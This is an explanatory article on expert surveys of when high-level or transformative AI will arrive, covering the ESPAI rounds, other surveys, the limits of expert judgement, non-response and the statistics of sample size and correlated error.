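# Expert surveys as a way to forecast transformative AI: what they measure, where they go wrong and how they have performed

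## What an expert survey of AI timelines is

In an expert survey of AI timelines, researchers ask people who work on artificial intelligence when they expect machines to reach a stated level of ability, and combine the answers into a forecast. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, ran an early one in 1972 with 67 computer scientists. The best-known modern series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among authors at leading AI venues. These surveys also get wide attention outside the field, and the paper on the 2016 round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

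### Why ask people

AI that remakes the economy has no precedent, so forecasters cannot count past cases the way a weather forecaster can count how often rain followed days like today. Some build explicit models instead, for instance by estimating how much computation a brain-like system would need and when that much will be affordable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which the median dates from such models range from 2052 to beyond 3000. These models still depend on opinion, because somebody has to judge their inputs.

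Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, defends the surveys by arguing, roughly, that governments already rely on a guess about a technology's future when they rush or restrain it. AI Impacts argues that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Grace does not claim that the surveys are very precise and recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

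A second defence, which is easier to sustain, is that surveys can test the claims people often make about what AI researchers believe, such as that none of them worries about catastrophe. For that purpose, respondents only need to be representative and understand the question; they do not need to be good forecasters. Much confusion about these surveys comes from treating a sound measurement of opinion as a sound forecast.

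### The event in the question

Most readers care about *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It makes a poor survey question because respondents would have to forecast the technology, its spread through the economy and the reaction of governments, and then decide how large a change counts as a revolution. Survey designers therefore ask about something narrower, usually what machines will be able to do.

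In ESPAI that substitute is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) prints the question's three instructions in full. Respondents should leave aside tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They should "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could do a job counts even if no firm buys it. They should also assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. Every HLMI date is therefore a conditional forecast, and a respondent who fears a world war this century has to set that fear aside.

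Other respondents get a question about *full automation of labour* (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". This question keeps the jury exception and the stress on feasibility but omits the assumption about undisrupted science.

Respondents put HLMI and FAOL decades apart, even though they are similar on paper, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. The difference may come from the wording. Neither is the same as transformative AI. Grace and colleagues note that AI could transform an economy without being general. Machines might also be able to do every job for some years before employers, regulators and customers let them. Anyone who uses an HLMI date as a date for transformative AI is adding their own assumptions about how capability leads to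 social change.

### What "50% by 2047" means

The headline result of the 2023 ESPAI was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. That leaves a 50% chance that HLMI arrives later or never, though readers often mistake the result for a prediction that HLMI will arrive in 2047.

A person who is unsure when something will happen can divide 100 percentage points of probability among the coming years, leaving some for "never". Let $F(t)$ be the total given to all years up to and including $t$. Plotted against time, $F$ is a curve that can only rise or stay level, called a cumulative distribution function. The *median* is the year when the curve reaches 50%. The person thinks the event is as likely to happen by that year as it is to happen later or never.

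The merged curve from 2023 put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The twenty years between account for 40 percentage points, an average of two a year, so someone who held this view would think HLMI unlikely to arrive in 2047 or any other single year. Neither its arrival in 2035 nor its absence in 2060 would refute the forecast. The median also doesn't show how wide the curve is. Two people can share a median of 2047 when one is nearly sure HLMI will arrive in the 2040s and the other would not be surprised by 2030 or 2150.

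The term "median" is also ambiguous, because analysts can calculate it in two ways. They can find the year by which each respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance and report the middle one. Or they can average all the respondents' probability curves and report the year when the average reaches 50%, which is how AI Impacts arrives at 2047. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the second method gives 2047. The first gives a later year, because two of the three respondents don't reach 50% until after 2047. Both methods are legitimate, and journalists seldom say which one produced a date.

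### The main surveys

Between Michie's survey and the first ESPAI, the most cited surveys were small. Seth Baum and colleagues surveyed attendees at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote to four groups, including participants at two specialist conferences and the hundred most cited authors in AI. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger survey from 2019, in which 524 of the 2,652 researchers invited responded. The newest project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025.

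| Survey and fieldwork | Who was asked | Respondents | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Computer with adult human-level intelligence | about 2022 |
| Baum, 2009 | Attendees at a conference on general AI | 21 | Passing the Turing test | about 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Four groups of AI researchers and theorists | 170 | Machine that does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
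| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences | 352 | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2136 |
| Gruetzemacher, 2018 | Attendees at three AI conferences | 165 | AI able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for | about 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | Machines able to do every, or almost every, present human task | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
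| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Standing panel of scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers | about 340 experts when the panel began | AI better than top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens by 2100 | 2050 |

The figures in the last column come from different questions, so they don't form a time series. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical worker, while ESPAI respondents have to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The LEAP question excludes physical work but requires performance at the 90th percentile of professionals. It also assumes the event will happen this century, which removes the latest dates and makes the median earlier. Only the ESPAI rows share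 a wording, so only they can show a change in opinion without further argument. Even the ESPAI figures are slightly inconsistent, since Grace and colleagues give 2061 as the HLMI median from 2016, while Zhang and colleagues give 2058 for the same survey.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and received responses from 1,580 of them. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

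### What an ESPAI respondent does

The 2023 round is the clearest example of the procedure. AI Impacts defined experts as everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six venues (five conferences and a journal) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%.

Researchers on the list received advance notice of the survey, then an invitation with a private link. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because mentioning human extinction might have attracted researchers who worried about it and put off those who scorned the idea. It also offered $50, after a pilot in which offering payment brought in substantially more responses. At least four reminders followed. Of the 18,459 working email addresses, 15% produced a response.

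The survey was an online questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. Software randomly selected which questions each person saw, so AI Impacts could ask the group many questions while keeping each person's share short. As a result, 1,714 of the 2,778 participants answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, so skipping explains little of the difference.

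The software also randomly assigned each respondent, with equal probability, to one of two formats for every question about dates. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, the respondent reads the definition of HLMI and states in how many years there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. In the *fixed-years* format, the respondent states the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Other milestones use 50 years as the last point. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it for comparison.) Either way, the survey records only three points on the respondent's curve, each pairing a number of years with a probability, such as "10 years, 10%; 25 years, 50%; 80 years, 90%".

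Respondents on the FAOL path first estimate when four occupations will be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next, they name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that will happen. They then answer the main question by giving their three pairs for all occupations together. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, each person estimates when four narrower milestones will become feasible. These come from a pool of 39 that includes folding laundry and building a payment website from scratch. A milestone counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year if it chose to.

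After the survey closes, the analysts discard sets of answers in which the probability falls as time passes, which is impossible, and enter "never" as 100 million years. They then fit a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions, to each remaining set of three pairs. The average of these curves is the *aggregate forecast*, and 2047 is a point on it.

### How LEAP differs

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, whereas LEAP surveys the same panel every month on changing topics such as robotics, security or the economy. LEAP selects its members rather than recruiting people because they have published papers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) lists AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters. These forecasters include *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent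 record on short-range questions. About 1,400 members of the public also take part, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the first rounds. LEAP puts the same question to several groups, so it can compare their answers, which ESPAI cannot do. In the spring 2026 round, the median superforecaster gave 2047 for the event in the table, three years before the median expert.

The questions also differ in kind. Many ask for forecasts that can be checked against measurements within a few years, such as the share of US electricity that AI will use in 2030 (the panel's early answer was 7%) or the share of working hours in which people will use generative AI (18%, compared with about 4% in late 2024).

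Survey results can be misread even when the question has a clear target. An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* summarized this as a "23% chance" of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after a reader objected. The two quantities can differ widely, since an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

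### Where the instrument can fail

Errors can enter at every stage of a survey, from choosing whom to invite to analysing the answers. The people invited know how AI systems work, but that may not help them judge how fast the field will progress. Most of them never answer, and their views may differ from those of the people who do. Respondents may interpret the definition differently, and the choice between the two answer formats shifts the dates. Few respondents already have a probability in mind, so many make one up on the spot and may be influenced by any number they see. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves require judgement. When AI Impacts repeats the survey, the sample changes, so a shift in the median may reflect new respondents as well as new beliefs.

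## What domain experts know, and what they do not

The usefulness of surveying AI researchers for forecasts depends on whether their research skill carries over to forecasting. Some of it should, especially for near-term questions about their own area. But the timing of HLMI, and even more so of transformative AI, also depends on factors that researchers have no special reason to understand.

### What working in the field teaches

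People inside a field often hear about results months before they are published. They also hear about failures, many of which are never published. Someone who has spent years on speech recognition remembers which problems looked hopeless before they were solved, and which remain unsolved despite every attempt. Grace and colleagues similarly argue that their respondents' familiarity with the technology and its history is a good basis for educated guesses.

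Researchers can also report on the pace of progress in their own area. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents compared progress in the first and second halves of their time in the area of AI where they had worked longest. Sixty percent said progress had been faster in the second half, and 17 percent said the first. The median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so a typical answer compares two periods of two or three years.

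The same questions produce a forecast without asking anyone to name a date. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they joined it. If someone joined $n$ years ago and puts that fraction at $f$, the whole distance takes $n/f$ years at a constant pace, so a person who has seen a quarter of it covered in five years gets 20 years. The median projection was 19 years. In respondents' direct forecasts, the aggregate probability reached 50% after 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL.

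It is mildly reassuring that 19 and 24 are close, since this suggests that HLMI dates are not far out of line with what people see in their own work. The comparison supports little more than that. Most respondents reported acceleration, so a projection that assumes a constant pace is probably too late. The formula, as Grace and colleagues print it, also counts from the year a respondent joined the area. Unless the analysts subtracted the years already worked, the remaining wait in the example is 15 years, not 20.

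A bigger difficulty is that human-level ability in one area is a different event from HLMI. Some respondents define their area by a method, such as reinforcement learning, and others by a result, such as recognising speech. Nobody knows what share of these areas must reach human level before machines can do every task. The same people also supplied both numbers, so a shared error about what "human level" requires would affect both.

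Some evidence also suggests that technical opinions have little influence on the dates people give. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to human-level machines, and then when such machines would exist. They wanted to see whether people who favoured different approaches would expect different dates, and found no relevant correlation. With 170 respondents, they could have missed a modest one. Still, if people based their dates on a technical view of what remains to be done, we would expect the dates to vary somewhat with that view.

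Many respondents may not have a well-developed view of when advanced AI will arrive. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to the timing of something like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### What else the forecast requires

Publishing a paper on computer vision teaches a person little about how much investors will spend on data centres, how quickly chips will improve or what governments will forbid. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" who may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of non-technical factors.

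The HLMI definition removes part of the problem, since it lets respondents set aside adoption and major disruptions to science. But a machine must do each task more cheaply than a person, so respondents still have to consider what computation and robots will cost compared with wages.

Respondents think AI progress has depended heavily on hardware, which chip designers and manufacturers understand better than they do. Grace and colleagues asked how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, funding, work on training data, better algorithms or the fall in the cost of computing. Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most. Many people answered 0% or 100%, however, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that some misread the question.

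AI researchers also know much more about their own work than about other people's. When respondents on the FAOL path named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers, 91, fell under computer and mathematical work, followed by 77 under the sciences and 56 under healthcare practitioners and technicians. Respondents also expected machines to replace AI researchers later than surgeons. They may be right, but we would expect the same pattern from people who know the difficulties of their own job in detail and see a surgeon's only from the outside. HLMI covers all of those jobs, so most of what respondents are asked to forecast is outside their own experience.

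### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasting is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political predictions. From the mid-1980s he collected predictions from experts and waited to see what happened. By 2003 he had more than 82,000 from 284 people in politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that a typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed.

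Tetlock's main finding was that experts were overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that events experts considered 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. He also thinks political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures, and that people mistake this for an ability to forecast.

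If AI researchers are overconfident to the same degree, their probability curves are too narrow. When a respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain year, the actual chance would be nearer 70%, and the true 90% date would be later, perhaps by decades. We can't infer from this overconfidence whether the median is too early or too late.

It is less clear how far the comparison holds. The HLMI question covers decades, which should make it harder than Tetlock's questions, which had to resolve while he was still running the study. But elections and coups depend on people reacting to one another, while AI capability depends partly on inputs such as computing power, whose growth has been steadier. An AI researcher may therefore have more evidence to work with than a specialist in Soviet politics did in 1988. Tetlock's figure also describes individual experts, while ESPAI reports an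 average over many. Averaging can cancel errors in different directions, but not a mistake that most of the field shares.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes from Tetlock's book that experts forecast badly, other people forecast worse, and simple algorithms beat both. Some readers take the book to show that experts are useless, but Collins's reading gives no reason to replace an AI researcher's guess with a columnist's. It does favour formal models, though the ones available for AI timelines disagree by centuries and none has a record of success at forecasting this kind of event.

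### When experience makes judgement reliable

Experts in some fields have remarkable judgement, and psychologists have a reasonable account of which fields these are. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals at work, set out to argue about when expert intuition can be trusted and ended up mostly agreeing. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had the chance to learn its regularities.

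Firefighting meets both conditions. Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered a single plan, which they recognised from more than a decade of earlier fires, and ran through it in their heads before acting. Experienced neonatal nurses could spot infants with a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how.

Clinical psychologists did much worse at predicting outcomes such as violence and reoffending. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinicians, with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas were more accurate in almost every case. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that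 the assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident about later candidates.

People learn from feedback only when it is quick and clear. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that even accurate feedback helps only if the task itself is predictable. People can still become skilled at some uncertain tasks. Kahneman and Klein classify poker as uncertain but regular, because the best moves reliably improve a player's chances. But they consider the outcomes of long-range political forecasting to be, to a good approximation, unpredictable.

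Like a firefighter, an AI researcher gets quick, clear feedback in daily work. A training run ends in hours or weeks with a visible score, and after a few hundred runs a researcher may well develop good intuition for which ideas will work. This experience doesn't include high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has never happened. Nobody has seen what the years before it look like, and researchers who in 2016 predicted when it would arrive still don't know how accurate they were. The growth of AI capability may be regular enough to forecast, but researchers have had no chance to practise forecasting HLMI.

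Researchers' intuitions therefore deserve most trust when the question is about the kind of research they do and will be answered soon. For example, they can draw on their weekly work to forecast whether a model will soon be able to replicate a published machine-learning study. Forecasting when AI will transform the economy is closer to the political forecasting that Kahneman and Klein consider hopeless.

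Their conditions apply to intuition, and a respondent could instead reason the question out, for example by extrapolating a trend in computing power. But a typical ESPAI respondent spends 16 minutes on the survey, which leaves little time for that. Even if respondents feel confident in their answers, that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as Kahneman's interviews illustrate.

### How much the choice of expert matters

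If AI expertise determined people's forecasts, similarly qualified groups should give similar dates, and the most accomplished experts might give different dates from their peers. The evidence on both points is mixed.

Müller and Bostrom chose groups with different outlooks. Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI mostly did not do technical work and were often critical of large claims. Those at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly did technical work and wanted the field to pursue general AI directly. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the hundred most cited living authors in AI, who were older than most academics and often American.

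| Group | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level machines | Median year for a 90% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years afterwards | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
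| Most cited authors | 29 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |

The groups' 50% dates were surprisingly close, given that one group had built its conferences around the goal of general AI and another had invited a prominent critic to give a keynote. Estimates varied far more within groups than between them. The groups differed more on what would follow human-level AI, where there is less evidence. AGI participants gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level, and the most cited authors gave 50%.

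The mix of groups still affected the headline figure. Müller and Bostrom's combined median, which the press often repeated as the view of "experts", was 2040. Only the AGI group had a median that early, while the other groups' medians were 2048 or later. AGI participants made up 42% of the sample, which pulled the combined median down to theirs. If Müller and Bostrom had reported only the median of the most cited authors, the headline figure would have been 2050.

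ESPAI draws on a broader and more uniform population, and its respondents differ most clearly by geography. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. Grace and colleagues found that Asian-educated respondents also expected it significantly sooner than North American-educated ones in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. It is hard to see how the place of a first degree could make anyone so much better informed about machine learning. Something other than technical knowledge, perhaps a general optimism about technology, must be affecting the answers of at least one group. The effect on the combined date is modest, since it would move by roughly a year if the share of Asian-educated respondents rose by ten percentage points.

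Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in forecast HLMI dates by seniority, measured by either citations or time in the field. They split about 200 people into quarters of between 36 and 65, so only a large difference would have shown up. They had more data on the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and again found little difference. Of all respondents, 58% put that chance at 5% or more, as did 56% of those with over 10,000 citations. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people with at least 20 years in their field.

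The lack of a seniority effect may be because citations measure what colleagues think of a person's research, and being good at research does little to help someone predict when HLMI will arrive. This is likelier than the profession having a settled view, because respondents' predictions differ widely. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' account of its methods that they vary so much that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average. Respondents seem only partly aware of the disagreement. When asked how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

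### A question that spans two fields

No single group has all the knowledge needed to forecast AI's economic effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants took eight hours on average, about 30 times as long as an ESPAI respondent spends.

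The experts forecast economic growth and other outcomes in the United States twice, once based on everything they believed and once assuming a particular pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by that year. This design separates beliefs about the technology from beliefs about its economic effects.

The groups nearly agreed when their forecasts were not tied to an AI scenario. All expected growth of about 2.5% a year in the late 2020s, and their medians for the late 2040s ranged from 2.5% to 3.0%. They differed more under the rapid scenario, where economists expected 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, superforecasters 4.0%, the public 4.5% and AI specialists 5.3%. An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5% growth and in about 13 at 5.3%.

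Everyone had read the same description of the machines, so most of that gap must come from different views of economics. Economists who expected only modest growth from transformative technology most often cited slow and uneven adoption, recalling that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Economists know more about all these subjects than machine-learning researchers do.

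Karger and colleagues divided the total spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into its sources. More than 80% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth under a given scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. Part of the 16.1% may be disagreement about AI, since two economists can read "rapid progress" and imagine different AI systems. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small because the participants' written reasons described similar systems.

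The economists may still be wrong. They tend to reason from earlier technologies, which fails if AI turns out to be unlike them, and judging whether it will be takes knowledge of AI. AI specialists may understand the machines but misjudge how fast hospitals and banks will use them. Anyone who forecasts transformative AI needs both kinds of knowledge. A survey that invites only people who publish machine-learning papers leaves out the economic kind, which on these figures is behind most of the disagreement about growth.

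### What respondents stand to gain

Experts may also have reasons to prefer one answer to another. An AI company can attract investors and recruits by saying that human-level machines are close, and its employees often own shares. But a company that hopes to avoid regulation might prefer to describe powerful AI as distant. Researchers who work on the dangers of AI can make their work seem more urgent by giving an early date. Academics have reason to be cautious, because a professor who predicts human-level AI within ten years may still be alive to be embarrassed if the forecast fails, which is less likely with a forecast of fifty years.

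AI researchers have particular reason to be cautious, because their field began with promises of human-level machines within a few decades. By 2012 the subject was awkward enough that Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" in their questionnaire. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" partly because "human-level intelligence" provoked resistance.

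Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants media attention should be strident and claim to know more than he does, and that the confident pundits journalists favour are on average worse forecasters than the hesitant ones. Anonymous surveys remove much of the temptation to exaggerate. ESPAI respondents get $50 and no publicity whatever date they give, but they also gain nothing by being right.

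Public statements and survey answers differ, which suggests that anonymity, or at least a wider choice of people, affects the forecasts. Karger and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The median AI specialist in their survey expected 8% in 2050, even under the rapid scenario. Perhaps chief executives exaggerate, or perhaps they know more about unreleased systems than the specialists in the sample, nearly half of whom worked in policy research. The survey results aren't enough to tell which.

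ESPAI compares industry with academia more directly, though Grace and colleagues report the comparison for the consequences of HLMI and not for its arrival date. The median industry respondent gave an extremely good outcome a 12.75% chance, and the median academic gave it 10%. Both gave an extremely bad outcome 5%. If working for a company distorts researchers' views of the consequences, the distortion is small.

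Even a large gap in dates would be hard to interpret, because people who already believe human-level AI is near have a reason to join a company trying to build it. Their beliefs may explain their jobs rather than the reverse. Müller and Bostrom's AGI participants chose their conferences in the same way. A panel such as LEAP could help separate the two explanations by comparing a member's forecasts before and after a move from a university to a company.

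## What a large sample can and cannot fix

ESPAI grew from 352 respondents in 2016 to 2,778 in 2023. The larger sample measures more precisely what AI researchers think on average. But the average researcher may be wrong about when HLMI will arrive, and adding respondents does much less to correct that error.

In a caption to their HLMI forecast, Grace and colleagues explain that the confidence interval is narrower around the 2023 curve than around the 2022 curve because the sample was larger, not because predictions converged. The interval shows roughly how far the curve might move if AI Impacts drew another sample from the same population. If every AI researcher answered, the interval would shrink to nothing, but the forecast could still be wrong by thirty years.

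### Why averaging stops helping

Averaging improves a forecast because some errors cancel. If one respondent's date is 20 years too early and another's is 20 years too late, their average is exactly right. But AI researchers read many of the same papers, and in 2023 they had all just watched the public reaction to ChatGPT. If this shared experience leads most of them to misjudge how hard robotics is, for example, their errors will be in the same direction and won't cancel.

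Let $s$ be the typical size of one person's error (its standard deviation) and $r$ the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The error variance of an average of $n$ forecasts is

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

and the typical error of the average is the square root of this. The formula splits each person's error into a part that everyone shares, with variance $rs^2$, and a personal part, with variance $(1-r)s^2$. Averaging divides the variance of the personal part by $n$ and leaves the shared part alone.

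Suppose $s$ is 20 years and $r$ is 0.3. The shared variance is 0.3 × 400 = 120 and the personal variance is 280. With 50 respondents the total is 120 + 280/50 = 125.6, so the typical error is about 11.2 years. With 2,778 respondents it is about 11.0 years. The additional 2,728 people reduce the typical error by only about three months. If the errors were independent, the same increase would cut the typical error from 2.8 years to 0.4.

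| Respondents | Typical error if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| 250 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| 2,778 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors about HLMI until HLMI arrives, and a correlation estimated from shorter-range forecasts might not apply to HLMI. But with any correlation well above zero, the first ten or so people still provide most of the benefit.

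The formula also assumes that errors have no overall tendency to be early or late. If the wording of a question pushes everyone's answer ten years later, the average of 50 answers is ten years too late, and so is the average of 50,000. The gap of about 70 years between ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL forecasts gives some reason to suspect this kind of bias, because sampling error can't plausibly explain it. If the questions describe nearly the same event, at least one of the forecasts is wrong by decades.

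### What more respondents do buy

A larger sample helps show whether a surprising result is noise. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), one group of respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and another estimated the chance that this would happen because humans failed to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second group's median should have been lower. It was 10%, compared with 5% for the first group.

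AI Impacts suggested that this inconsistency might be noise, since the groups had only 162 and 149 members. In 2023 the questions received 661 and 1,321 answers, and the medians were again 10% and 5%, so the larger sample did not remove the inconsistency. It did make noise a less likely explanation than AI Impacts' alternative, that people tend to find a specific story more probable than a vague one that includes it.

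A large sample also lets analysts check whether the choice of population affects the results. The 2023 switch from two venues to six might have made the results hard to compare with earlier rounds, but Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for HLMI differed by only about three months between authors from the original two conferences and the rest. This is good evidence that the HLMI date doesn't depend much on which AI conferences the organisers choose, but weak evidence that the date is right, because groups that share the same mistakes would also give similar answers.

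### How many people answer each question

Few of the published 2023 results rest on all 2,778 respondents. The HLMI forecast uses 1,714 answers and the FAOL forecast 774, while each of the 39 narrower milestones received only about 250. Respondents were split between the two answer formats, so about 125 people answered each milestone question in each format.

Earlier rounds had even fewer answers per question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports between 24 and 52 answers for each milestone. If half of 24 respondents agree with a statement, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points. It is about 6 points with 250 respondents and 2 points with 2,778.

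These smaller numbers matter when someone cites a change in the forecast for a single milestone. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 21 of 32 milestones moved earlier. Grace and colleagues tested each change using the answers in the fixed-probabilities format, and only seven of the 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level. For the milestone of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, the 95% interval for the change ran from about seven years earlier to seven years later. There were too few answers to show whether opinion on that milestone moved. The HLMI question had far more answers, and its change was clearly significant.

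### What small surveys can still do

If shared error is large, 50 well-chosen people can forecast nearly as well as several thousand. Organisers may therefore gain more accuracy from more varied respondents, which should lower $r$, than from a larger sample. In the table, reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 with 50 respondents cuts the typical error from 11.2 years to 6.9, far more than adding thousands of similar people would. This is a reason to mix AI researchers with economists and generalist forecasters. Organisers of a small survey can also more easily ask each person for hours of thought and written reasons, which may reduce individual errors.

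Small samples are much worse for measuring opinion, especially in subgroups. *Expert Survey* (2025) reports the views of 53 specialists on research priorities in AI reliability and security. Despite extensive outreach, the organisers fell short of their target, and several sub-areas drew too few answers for robust quantitative conclusions. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers couldn't check whether respondents had favoured their own research areas. They advise readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

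Organisers of a small survey can, however, recruit people in person. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes how Gruetzemacher's team approached randomly selected attendees at conferences in 2018 and emailed the survey to those who agreed to take part. They collected 406 addresses and received 164 complete responses, a completion rate of 40.4%. This rate excludes everyone who declined in person, so it can't be compared directly with ESPAI's much lower response rate.

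### The people who do not answer

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites do not respond. If their views differ from the respondents' views, the survey has *non-response bias*.

| ESPAI round | Researchers contacted | Responses | Response rate | Answers on HLMI | Answers on FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 259 | 97 |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 461 | 202 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,714 | 774 |

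(The 2016 figures for HLMI and FAOL include answers the analysts later removed as invalid.) The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands of people who did not respond, which suggests a response rate below 10%.

The response rate can also be lower for a particular question than for the whole survey. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 20% of the invited researchers responded, but *Forecasting AI Progress* uses only 296 of the 524 responses, so its forecasts come from 11% of the people invited. Most of the unused responses had no answers to the forecasting questions, in some cases perhaps because a technical error had left questions out of part of the survey.

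AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this kind. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which had a median response rate of 26% but implied a rate of around 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, with similar size and recruitment, had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited competently, but not that the 15% who answered think like the 85% who didn't.

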